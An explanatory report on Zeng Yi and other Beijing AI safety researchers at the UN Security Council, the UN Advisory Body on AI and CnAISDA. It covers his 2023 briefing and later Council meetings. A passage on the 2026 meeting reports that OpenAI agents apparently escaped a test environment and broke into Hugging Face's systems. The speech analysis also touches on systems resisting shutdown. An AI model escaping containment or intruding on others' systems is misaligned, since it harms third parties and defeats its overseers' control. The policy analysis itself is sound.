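# Beijing AI safety researchers at the United Nations and in the China AI Safety and Development Association

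## The institutes, the people and three ways of representing them

Since 2023, a few researchers from institutes in Beijing have spoken about the risks of artificial intelligence at United Nations bodies. The best known is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023 and joined the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI that October. In February 2025, the Institute of Automation and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) appeared on the membership list of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

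Some of these activities represent the Chinese government more directly than others, though a news reader could take them all for the government speaking. Telling them apart requires knowing a little about the institutes, Zeng's many posts, and the difference between a government's delegate, an individual expert and an organisation on a membership list.

### AI safety institutes and the word *anquan*

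In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) define an AI safety institute as a government-backed organisation responsible for reducing risks from AI. Some of these institutes focus mainly on catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure or the loss of human control over an advanced system. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and ten jurisdictions had launched one by February 2025.

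*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier survey by Elmgren and Guest for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the work of the British and American institutes into technical research, safety standards and international cooperation. The technical research includes evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it would help a user with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. This work is expensive, and the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues.

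Governments use the label "AI safety institute" loosely. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced systems might be hard to control. Britain has since renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, notes that the same two characters appear in the Chinese for "national security" and "cybersecurity". At the international summits the word plainly refers to AI safety, but inside China it carries both senses. It also has political weight there, since a balance between *anquan* and development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages.

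The ambiguity has practical effects. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Singer and colleagues describe as aimed mainly at keeping politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. A foreign reader may well take "safety evaluation" to mean a test for help with pathogens. One testing programme can also cover both senses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, runs an evaluation platform named Fangsheng that, according to IAPS, checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks apparently also looks for AI outputs that appeal for rights, which is relevant to the concern that AI systems might one day act against human control. A Chinese institute's claim to work on AI *anquan* is therefore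 hard to interpret without knowing which tests it runs.

### Two institutes in Beijing

The Institute of Automation, which the research organisation registry ROR (2018) dates to 1956, is the older of the two by six decades. Some sources abbreviate it as CASIA. It belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and so is part of the central state's research system. Zeng's laboratory and his centre for AI ethics are both there. The staff list in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Team* includes seven research fellows, all from the Institute of Automation, and five "collaborating fellows", who are scholars with affiliations in Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In staffing terms, the centre is a unit of the institute with foreign associates, despite the word "international" in its name.

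The city of Beijing opened BAAI on 14 November 2018 to help carry out the Zhiyuan plan, an action plan for AI that it issued the same day. Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records that the minister of science and technology and the mayor of Beijing attended the launch, and that Huang, who headed the university's computer science department, became dean.

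Accounts differ slightly on who founded the academy. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) credits the science ministry and the municipal government, while the Beijing Municipal Government names its own science and technology commission and Haidian District. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) reports that the commission and the district set up the academy with the ministry's support, which would reconcile the two accounts.

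DigiChina's 2020 profile describes BAAI as having government funding and access to government data. It lists the other backers as Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi. The Academy of Sciences is therefore both the parent of the Institute of Automation and a sponsor of BAAI, and the two institutes were never rivals with separate staffs.

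BAAI's recruiting widened the overlap further. It planned to enrol 300 leading researchers over three years as "Zhiyuan scholars", with a generous stipend and the freedom to choose any project not on an unpublished list of exclusions. Of the first 65 scholars, only four worked in the private sector; the others held posts at universities and research institutes. According to Huanqiu, Huang told a conference about a year after the founding that the academy follows rules Beijing issued in 2018 for "new-type" research institutions. He said it supports talented people while respecting the interests of the universities, institutes and firms already involved. By 2021 the city counted more than 260 people on BAAI's research team, 94 of them part-time scholars. A professor could therefore take a BAAI title without leaving his employer, as Zeng did.

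Elmgren and Guest call BAAI government-backed, as do Singer and colleagues, but BAAI has described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution". It did so in a statement, quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, after the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in March 2025. The list is a register of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives as the reason that BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI called the decision baseless.

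The two descriptions are compatible. BAAI is a non-profit outside the ministries, but a city government created it, with a minister present. It differs from the Institute of Automation mainly in level and form, since BAAI is a municipal foundation with corporate and university sponsors and the Institute of Automation is part of the national academy. Neither is a government department, and neither has any evident power to commit the Chinese state to anything. According to DigiChina's 2025 article, all the institutions in CnAISDA are subject to state supervision, so neither institute can claim the independence from the state that a British or American charity might.

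### Zeng Yi's posts

Zeng works on AI ethics and safety and on brain-inspired AI, which models systems on how brains function. He first drew wide notice outside his field in May 2019 with a set of guidelines for AI research, use and governance. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), lists him as lead drafter, affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and BAAI as the body that led the release. The text already encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, systems that match or exceed people in all areas.

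China Services Info's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* quoted Zeng on the principles as "BAAI director", but Huang headed BAAI at the time and Zeng directed one of its centres. Sources also differ on the centre's name. DigiChina's 2020 profile calls it AI Ethics and Safety, the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng* calls it AI Ethics and Governance, and BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, a biography on the website of his brain-inspired AI project, calls it AI Ethics and Sustainable Development.

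It is unclear when he gave up the BAAI post. He still used both affiliations in November 2020, on the title slide of Zeng (2020), *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*. An apparently newer version of BrainCog's *Yi Zeng* lists only posts connected with the Academy of Sciences. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) and Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* both mention his seat on the UN Advisory Body but no post at BAAI. There is good evidence that Zeng was a BAAI figure in 2019 and 2020, but none in these biographies that he held a BAAI post while he served at UN headquarters.

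Most of his biographies are undated, so some starting dates are unclear. The current version of *Yi Zeng*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), must date from after October 2023 because it mentions the Advisory Body. The latest dated notice is Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025), about a lecture he gave at Peking University that November.

| Post | What the evidence allows one to say about dates | Source |
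|---|---|---|
| Professor, Institute of Automation | At the Academy of Sciences by May 2019; at the institute in November 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Yenching Academy |
| Director of the AI ethics centre at BAAI | In post in January 2020; BAAI affiliation still in use in November 2020; end date unknown | DigiChina; Zeng |
| Director, International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Institute of Automation | Start date unknown; in post after October 2023 | UNIDIR |
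| Founding director, Center for Long-term AI | Start date unknown; in post after October 2023 | UNIDIR |
| Founding dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Institute launched in September 2024; in post in November 2025 | DigiChina; Yenching Academy |
| Founding director, Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment | In post by April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI |

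The fifth row causes the most confusion. Beijing-AISI is a municipal institute, though its English abbreviation looks like that of a national one. According to a description at Beijing Normal University, it works under the supervision of Beijing's bureau of economy and information technology. It opened fourteen months after Zeng briefed the Security Council and eleven months after the Advisory Body convened, so he could not have been representing it when he spoke to the Council or when the Secretary-General picked him for the Advisory Body. Introducing him as "the head of Beijing's AI safety institute, who warned the Security Council" attaches a title from 2024 to a speech from 2023.

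Zeng has also long advised his own government. In BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, he lists membership since 2019 of the science ministry's National Governance Committee of Next Generation AI, which Singer and colleagues describe as a high-level body that helps shape China's AI governance policies. Since 2020 he has sat on the AI committee of the national science ethics committee and has been a consultation expert for China's National Commission for UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation. The same list includes his roles in expert groups at the World Health Organization (from 2019) and UNESCO (from 2020 and again from 2022), and later on the Advisory Body. The UNIDIR fellowship brings his UN roles to five.

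Most of the UN roles in this history belong to Zeng. His five seats are evidence that UN officials know and trust him, and perhaps that each appointment made the next more likely. They would be better evidence that UN officials were listening to a Beijing school of AI safety if five researchers from different institutes held them.

### Delegates, experts and member institutions

A delegate acts for a government, which chooses him, can instruct and replace him, and answers for what he signs. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, for example, a vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to DigiChina's 2025 article. The other delegates were academics with jobs much like Zeng's, so a speaker's profession is a poor guide to whether he represents a government.

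An expert serving in a personal capacity speaks for himself. The UN Secretary-General appointed Zeng to the Advisory Body on this basis, so his views there committed neither the Chinese government nor the Institute of Automation. An expert with this legal status can still have official ties, and someone who sits on a ministry's governance committee at home has good reasons to know official policy and to avoid embarrassing the ministry. How far that shaped what Zeng said at the UN can be judged only by comparing his statements with the Chinese government's on the same occasions.

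CnAISDA lists BAAI and the Institute of Automation as member organisations, so their membership does not require any particular person to do anything. When the association's website appeared in early 2025, it named eight constituent institutions and ten experts, but it did not include a director or a description of the experts' role. Being listed is evidence of affiliation, but it does not show whether an institution contributes staff, money or research, or whether a given professor there has any say.

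The association's standing is hard to define because it claims to represent more than its members. It describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with comparable institutions abroad, but after dozens of interviews Singer and colleagues still found its exact relationship to the Chinese government unclear. It is a network of research institutes that speaks for a country, with government support of an uncertain kind, which places it somewhere between an official delegation and a private association. One person can also represent others in several ways, as Zeng did. By the spring of 2025 he was a professor at a CnAISDA member institution, an adviser to the science ministry, the dean of a municipal institute that was not on the association's list, and a UN expert. His role on a given day depended on who had invited him and in what capacity he had accepted.

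## Zeng Yi's briefing to the UN Security Council, July 2023

Zeng addressed the Security Council on the morning of Tuesday, 18 July 2023, at its first formal meeting on AI. Some secondary sources put the meeting in October, the month in which the Secretary-General convened the Advisory Body, but the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), confirms the July date. The record also contains the speech China's ambassador gave later that morning, so readers can compare Zeng's remarks with his government's.

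### How the Council came to hear him

Britain held the Council's rotating presidency that month and made a meeting on AI one of its signature events. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the meeting as part of a wider British campaign. The government had published a white paper on regulating AI in March, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the Bletchley Park summit in June.

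The Council had already held meetings on related subjects, including cybersecurity and technology in peacekeeping in 2021, and technology and security in 2022. China had also held a meeting on emerging technologies with Kenya and Mexico in May 2021, under the "Arria formula", which Council members use for informal discussions outside the official programme.

Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, sent the Secretary-General a concept note, a short paper that a Council presidency uses to guide a discussion. Woodward (2023), in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, listed "frontier risks" that ranged from disinformation and cyberattacks to the design of weapons of mass destruction. She also wrote that many leading experts had warned that more general AI, not yet developed, could endanger humanity, so that risk was within the meeting's scope before any expert spoke.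 Her three guiding questions, none of which called for a decision, asked how members could promote safe AI, use it in UN peace work and monitor its risks.

The note listed three briefers: Secretary-General António Guterres; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Zeng, described as a professor at the Institute of Automation. The Council invited Clark and Zeng under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which lets it hear people it considers competent to supply information. A rule 39 briefer has no vote and is not a delegate of any state.

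Woodward did not explain why Britain picked Zeng. In a report that the South China Morning Post ran as *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*, Reuters described him as co-director of the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, so he already had a British connection. Britain may also have wanted a Chinese academic to balance a speaker from an American company, but that is a guess. He seems to have spoken by video link, since a photo caption in the United Nations' *Security Council Meets on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes him as "on screens".

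### What Zeng argued

Zeng told the Council that he was sharing "my personal view" and began with what AI could do for peace. He said that researchers who apply AI to the UN's development goals put most of their effort into education and health care, and very little into biodiversity, climate action or peace. He wanted people to use AI to detect disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend computer networks instead of attacking them. He also described an AI "culture-interaction engine" from his own work, which looks for common features among UNESCO World Heritage Sites.

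The core of the speech is an argument about what AI lacks. In his order, and with the connections made explicit, it runs:

1. Current AI, including generative AI, processes information and seems intelligent, but it has no real understanding.
2. People therefore cannot trust it as a responsible agent to help them make decisions.
3. So AI should not make life-and-death decisions, conduct diplomacy or pretend to be human.
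4. In the near term, AI may exploit human weaknesses. People have found no protection against this, and AI would not know what "humans, death and life" mean.
5. In the long term, people have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades.
6. So both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction.

He described the third step in the most detail. He accepted that the world had no broad consensus on lethal autonomous weapons, but thought it clear that AI should not directly decide who dies. He also wanted AI kept out of negotiations between countries because it might amplify human failings such as deception and distrust, with possibly catastrophic results. He objected to chatbots that write "I think" and "I suggest", since an AI model has no "I".

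Zeng asked for "adequate, effective and responsible" human control over every weapon system that uses AI, and for measures to stop such systems spreading. He added that designers must avoid overloading the people in control with information. He said humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. He led up to this point by recalling a boy who had asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could deflect an asteroid. Zeng thought the idea scientifically doubtful and very risky, but better than using AI to help people attack one another with nuclear weapons.

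Zeng asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security that would cover near-term and long-term problems. He argued that experts could work more flexibly than diplomats, reach a scientific consensus more easily and then help Council members decide. He also wanted the UN to play the central role in building a global framework for AI.

### Does the argument hold?

The first three steps of Zeng's argument work if the second is read narrowly. Taken literally, the claim that AI cannot be trusted to help with decisions is too strong and conflicts with his own advice, since a government that uses AI to detect disinformation is using it to help decide what to do. He needs only the weaker claim that a system cannot bear responsibility for a choice it does not understand. He came close to saying this when he advised using generative AI as an assistant but never as a replacement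 for human judgement. The ban on machines deciding to kill then follows, because someone must be able to answer for a death.

Zeng's claim that current AI has no understanding is disputed, and he offered the Council no test for it. His conclusion depends on this claim less than he implied, because a machine might understand a great deal and still be something nobody can hold to account.

Lack of understanding gives much weaker support to the claim about extinction. A system that has no idea what death is cannot refrain from an action because it would kill someone, but this is dangerous only if the system is doing something that could kill people. Zeng did not describe how exploiting human weaknesses would lead to everyone's death. Chatbots that manipulate their users could do serious harm without coming close to causing extinction.

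Other parts of the speech suggest an argument about near-term risk that Zeng did not spell out. AI systems that take part in diplomacy could deepen distrust between states, and AI with influence over nuclear weapons decisions could turn that distrust into war. The argument is coherent and suits a body responsible for peace and security. It would better support a claim of catastrophic risk than one of extinction risk, because even a large nuclear war might leave survivors.

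The near-term argument also raises a problem for his main remedy. If AI can exploit human weaknesses, it can exploit those of the person controlling an AI-enabled weapon. His warning about overload covers an operator who is tired or confused, but not one whom the system has misled.

His long-term argument does not depend on the first step. A superintelligence would presumably understand death, and Zeng worries that it would have no motive to prevent ours. But a system with no reason to protect people does not necessarily have a reason to harm them. AI safety researchers usually explain why indifference could still be deadly by arguing that a very capable system with almost any large goal would compete with people for resources or resist being switched off, but Zeng did not make that argument.

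Zeng said his group's preliminary research suggested that people may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He may have meant that a superintelligence would see little reason to spare a species that treats others badly. The proposal was unusual because most technical work on the problem tries to change the machine rather than the people who make it. He acknowledged that it might need decisions by the whole human species.

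Some of the roughness may come from transcription. In the record, both near-term and long-term AI could cause extinction because of the lack of protection against manipulation. In the text on his centre's website, Zeng (2023), *AI for the good of international peace and security*, that lack explains only the short-term risk, and superintelligence explains the long-term one. The website version is the better guide to his reasoning, though the record is closer to what the Council heard.

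### Zeng, Zhang Jun and Jack Clark

China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, spoke after the ministers from Britain, Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates. The comparison below uses the UN's verbatim record for all three men.

| Subject | Zeng | Zhang Jun | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A tool that seems intelligent but understands nothing | A "double-edged sword" at an early stage | A kind of labour that companies can sell, and that its makers do not understand |
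| Worst outcome | Human extinction, in the near or long term | Risks "beyond human control"; use by terrorists | Biological weapons; unpredictable systems; a few companies holding too much power |
| Weapons | Human control over all AI-enabled weapons | No "autonomous machine killing"; no use of AI to seek military hegemony | No proposal |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans make the final decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
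| Who should act | The UN, with an expert working group of the Council | The UN as coordinator, with each country free to set its own rules | Governments that can test AI systems themselves |
| Other countries' conduct | No criticism | Accuses "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony | Praises several countries' interest in testing, including China's |

Zeng and Zhang both wanted people to keep control of AI and the UN to play a central role. Zhang said that humankind must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway wild horse, the image that made the headlines. He also suggested that the Council study how AI affects conflicts. This resembled Zeng's proposal for a working group, but Zhang did not mention that proposal or ask for a new body.

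Unlike Zeng, the ambassador argued that developing countries should have equal access to AI and more say over it. He also listed Chinese policies going back to the national AI plan of 2017, and complained of "exclusive clubs" and of attempts to obstruct other countries' technology. The English copy in Zhang (2023), *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, has "a certain developed country" in the singular, which points more clearly to the United States. Zeng did not mention Chinese policy or criticise any government.

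Clark was concerned that people do not understand AI systems, and compared the industry to engineers who build engines without knowing the science of combustion. So he wanted governments to learn to test AI for dangerous abilities and defects, and warned that regulation would fail if it began with grand policy ideas and no way of measuring anything. Zeng was concerned instead that AI systems do not understand people. He proposed a framework and a working group but no tests that either might use, so Clark's warning is a fair challenge to his proposal.

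Clark also spoke favorably of China's rules, naming its new regulation on generative AI among the policies that stressed "safety testing and evaluation". He was mainly concerned with tests for misuse and hidden flaws, whereas the *anquan* evaluations in that regulation are mostly about political content. No one in the Council's discussion remarked on this difference in meaning.

### Did he speak for the Chinese state?

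There are reasons to think so. Zeng worked for a state academy, the Council invited him under that affiliation, and he was already an adviser to the science ministry. Some of his closing words were also close to the language of Chinese diplomacy. He spoke of "a shared future for all", while Zhang spoke of "a community of a shared future for humankind". Zeng also said "we have already affirmed" that a nuclear war cannot be won, repeating a sentence that the leaders of the five permanent members had issued jointly in January 2022. It is odd for a private individual to say "we" in that context.

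Zeng also did not mention the use of AI for state surveillance, censorship or repression, a subject that embarrasses Beijing. Guterres raised authoritarian surveillance, and the American representative said that no state should use AI to censor or repress people. Clark did not mention the subject either, so Zeng's omission is weak evidence that he was avoiding it.

The text then appeared in Global Times, a newspaper published by the Communist Party's People's Daily. A note under the version on Zeng's website dates the article to 19 July, the day after the meeting. The newspaper version omits the greeting and the sentence about his "personal view". The cut looks less suspicious given that an editor turning a speech into an article would naturally remove its opening, and that the phrases "in my opinion" and "in my own view" remain later in the text. Publication shows that editors at a party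 newspaper found the speech acceptable, including its passage on extinction, and perhaps that they liked having a Chinese scientist at the Council to write about. It does not show that officials drafted the speech or approved it beforehand.

The evidence that Zeng was not speaking for the government is stronger. China had its own seat on the Council and used it, so it did not need a professor to deliver its message. Britain had invited Zeng, and Zhang thanked him and Clark in a single sentence, as most other delegates did. If Zeng had been speaking for the government, one would expect him to repeat at least some of its complaints about technological blockades, or Zhang to express some support for the working group, but the record shows neither.

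Zeng went further than China's ambassador, Zhang, most clearly on nuclear weapons, which Zhang did not mention. Zeng told the Council that humans should control the decision to use them, sixteen months before Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed that principle in Lima in November 2024. He was not repeating an agreed government position, though he may have known that Beijing would not object to the principle. Nothing shows that his speech influenced the later commitment.

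Zeng most likely chose his own subjects and kept within what his government could tolerate. His UN hosts and the Chinese mission both treated him as an expert. His extinction warning was not Chinese policy, since nothing in the ambassador's speech went that far.

### What the meeting produced

The Council took no decision. A briefing of this kind need not end in a resolution, and Britain had not asked for one. The president thanked the "technical experts" and closed the meeting at 12.15 p.m., a little over two hours after it began.

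No member took up the working group in its speech, and several doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject. Brazil's ambassador called it premature to see AI mainly through the lens of peace and security, and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Ghana wanted the wider UN membership to lead. Russia's representative said that the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us", and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. He and Brazil's ambassador both pointed to an existing General Assembly working group on information technology that was open to all members.

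Zeng's extinction warning also drew little response. No other speaker used the word "extinction", although Guterres mentioned "existential risks" and Ecuador's ambassador spoke of an "existential challenge". Mozambique's deputy foreign minister came nearest to proposing a policy, saying that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. The UN summary issued at the time, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, left out the condition and reported him as noting credible evidence of "a real risk". The only line of Zeng's that another speaker quoted was about chatbots. Switzerland's ambassador repeated his demand that AI "should never, ever pretend to be human".

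Zeng told the Council that it could not solve the problem that day. Afterwards he told Global Times, in a report that Village Voice News reposted, that speakers agreed on using AI to support peace but that this was a long way off.

Guterres told the meeting that he was about to convene an advisory board on AI, which became the Advisory Body that Zeng joined three months later. Guterres had already mentioned the plan at a UN conference in Geneva on 6 July, so Zeng's briefing did not lead to the board's creation. The briefing may have helped Zeng's selection by making him better known at UN headquarters, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

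### Later Council meetings on AI

The Council held further formal meetings on AI in December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. None of the known outside briefers at those meetings was a researcher from a Beijing institute.

The United States held the presidency for the meeting of 19 December 2024, the Council's 9821st according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting, and the outside experts were Yann LeCun, then of Meta, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. South Korea convened an open debate on 24 September 2025, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, presided. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford as the expert briefers alongside Guterres.

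By 2026 the Council had turned more to company executives for briefings. France convened the meeting of 23 September, and a European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said its main aim was to draw attention to the practical dangers of AI systems that escape control. A Reuters report in Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, described briefings by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of the AI platform Hugging Face, and Bengio.

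In 2023 Zeng had warned the Council about loss of control mostly from first principles. Three years later, Delangue described an actual case to it. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of his company, Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model in its defence because comparable American ones carried more restrictions.

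The Chinese speaker quoted in the press was again the ambassador, Fu Cong. He asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). This was close to Zhang's request in 2023 for systems to warn of risks and respond to them. Zeng's influence is not needed to explain the continuity, since Zhang had already included human control in the government's own speech.

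The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have taken part. Moonshot is a commercial developer based in Beijing. The day before the meeting, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say* carried a Reuters report that the Council had invited both companies to make statements, though one source cautioned that the plans could still change. The accounts of the meeting in Arab News and Hürriyet Daily News mention neither company.

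*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang Weilan, Global Times, 2026) cited Chinese experts who saw the invitation as a sign of Chinese companies' growing role in AI governance. It called the meeting the Council's second on AI, when it was at least the fourth. Even if the companies did speak, they would have been unlikely to fill Zeng's place. Reuters noted that the heads of China's leading AI developers had rarely discussed in public whether AI systems might deceive people, evade control or cause catastrophic harm.

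## The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024

António Guterres had promised the Security Council an advisory board on AI, an idea that originated in his 2020 plan for digital cooperation. He announced the members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023. Two Chinese academics, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, helped write its proposals for the UN. Zeng had previously only addressed the Security Council. Their contributions are hard to isolate because they wrote with 37 other people.

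### How Guterres chose the members

Guterres gave his reasons in a United Nations video message, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*. As generative AI "exploded in popularity", he wanted advice on how to share its benefits and deal with its immediate and long-term risks. He also cited serious concerns that a small group of countries and companies held the power of AI.

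The body's terms of reference, annexed to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), provided for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, plus a secretary. The secretary was Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, whose office supported the work with money from outside donors. Member states could nominate people, and the UN also issued a public call for candidates. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the UN received more than 2,000 nominations for what became 39 seats, and the members came from 33 countries. Their term was 12 months.

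All members served in a personal capacity, although they included the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, a Spanish secretary of state and Singapore's chief AI officer. Neither Chinese member held a comparable government post.

Journalists still described the members as if they were delegates. Trivium China's newsletter item *The UN is getting in on AI governance* (2023) reported that "representatives from over 30 countries", including China, had joined, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Creates Advisory Body to Address AI Governance* (2023) also called the members "representatives". The UN had invited this reading by putting a country after every name except Gill's in its own announcement, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

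That announcement does not identify who nominated each member. The Chinese government may have nominated Zeng, Zhang or both, or they may have answered the public call. A government nomination would show that officials found the candidate acceptable, but not that they gave the candidate instructions.

### Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan

Zeng had already worked in the UN system as an expert for UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists his posts at the Institute of Automation and two networks he led, one on AI for the UN's development goals and the other on military AI and arms control. He also chaired a committee on "mind computation" at the Chinese Association for AI.

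Zhang is a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law's Institute of Data Law in Beijing. She writes about internet law and the regulation of algorithms, and has led research on algorithm regulation and AI governance with money from China's national social science fund. Her books include one on governing algorithms and one on liability for virtual property, and she translated a volume on American and Asian feminist law. She brought knowledge of how a state writes rules for software, which Zeng's technical and ethical work did not cover.

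She may also have been closer than Zeng to Chinese rule-making. Her UN biography lists contributions to legislation and an expert seat on an industry ministry committee. DES's *Linghan Zhang*, a conference speaker page, also lists a cybersecurity law committee of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Zeng had a seat on the science ministry's governance committee, so together they had advisory ties to three ministries.

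Zhang works in Beijing, but not at an AI safety institute. None of the body's 39 members is listed as affiliated with BAAI. Of the two Beijing institutes that CnAISDA later listed, only the Institute of Automation employed a member of the body.

### From the interim report to the final one

The members had to deliver a first report by the end of 2023, and they finished it in under two months. In this interim report they set out five principles:

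1. People should govern AI inclusively, by and for the benefit of all.
2. They must govern it in the public interest.
3. They should develop rules for AI in step with rules for data.
4. Governance must be universal and networked, and involve companies and civil society as well as states.
5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments.

They also ranked seven functions that international institutions might perform from soft to hard, with scanning for new developments and building scientific consensus at the soft end and setting norms and enforcing compliance at the hard end. The ranking later let governments accept some functions while refusing others.

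The advisory body spent the first five months of 2024 on consultations. Its members held 18 "deep dives", expert discussions on subjects from farming to peace and security, with more than 500 participants. They received more than 250 written submissions, held over a hundred online discussions and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. Gill's office visited China from 9 to 12 April, and the list of engagements also includes a conference in Macau that month and trips to Silicon Valley, Brussels and Paris. The list does not include the people Gill's staff met in China, so it does not show what Zeng or Zhang did.

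In May the envoy's office polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries about risk. Fourteen were Chinese nationals and 72 were American. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

Comments on the interim report influenced the final one. Commenters gave the most support to the principle about the UN Charter and human rights. They complained that the members had said too little about how companies obtain and use training data, and the final report includes a recommendation on this. They also said that functions such as verification and enforcement would first need treaties, and that nobody had yet made the case for them.

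### The seven recommendations

The UN published the advisory body's final report on 19 September 2024. The body's members argued that international rules for AI had three gaps: many countries had no say in them, existing initiatives did not fit together, and commitments often led to no action. Their best evidence was for the first gap. They examined seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Seven countries had joined them all: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States.

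| Recommendation | What the members proposed |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | Volunteer experts, perhaps 30 to 50, publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appear |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | Governments, companies and civil society meet twice a year, compare policies and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents |
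| AI standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies, civil society and scientists keep a register of definitions and standards, debate them and look for gaps |
| Capacity development network | Centres linked to the UN offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and entrepreneurs |
| Global fund for AI | Public and private donors pay for computing, data sets and testing tools in countries that cannot obtain them |
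| Global AI data framework | An existing UN agency starts work on common principles for training data, including its origin and use |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A small staff reporting to the Secretary-General supports the other proposals and advises him |

None of these would give the UN power over a company or a government. The scientific panel and the dialogue would produce information, and the network and the fund would distribute resources. The fund would be the expensive part. The members estimated that AI capacity-building needed $350 million to $1 billion a year, including equipment and services that companies might donate.

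The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), an entry in a policy database, credits the recommendations with inspiring member states when they adopted the Global Digital Compact later that September. The final report is unlikely to have shaped the compact much, because governments had almost finished negotiating it when the report came out. The interim report and the members' briefings to governments could have had more influence. The clearest result is the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025 along the lines of the first recommendation.

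### The options they declined

The terms of reference invited detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. The members discussed such an agency at length and decided not to recommend it for the time being. They wrote that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in creating an expensive new organisation.

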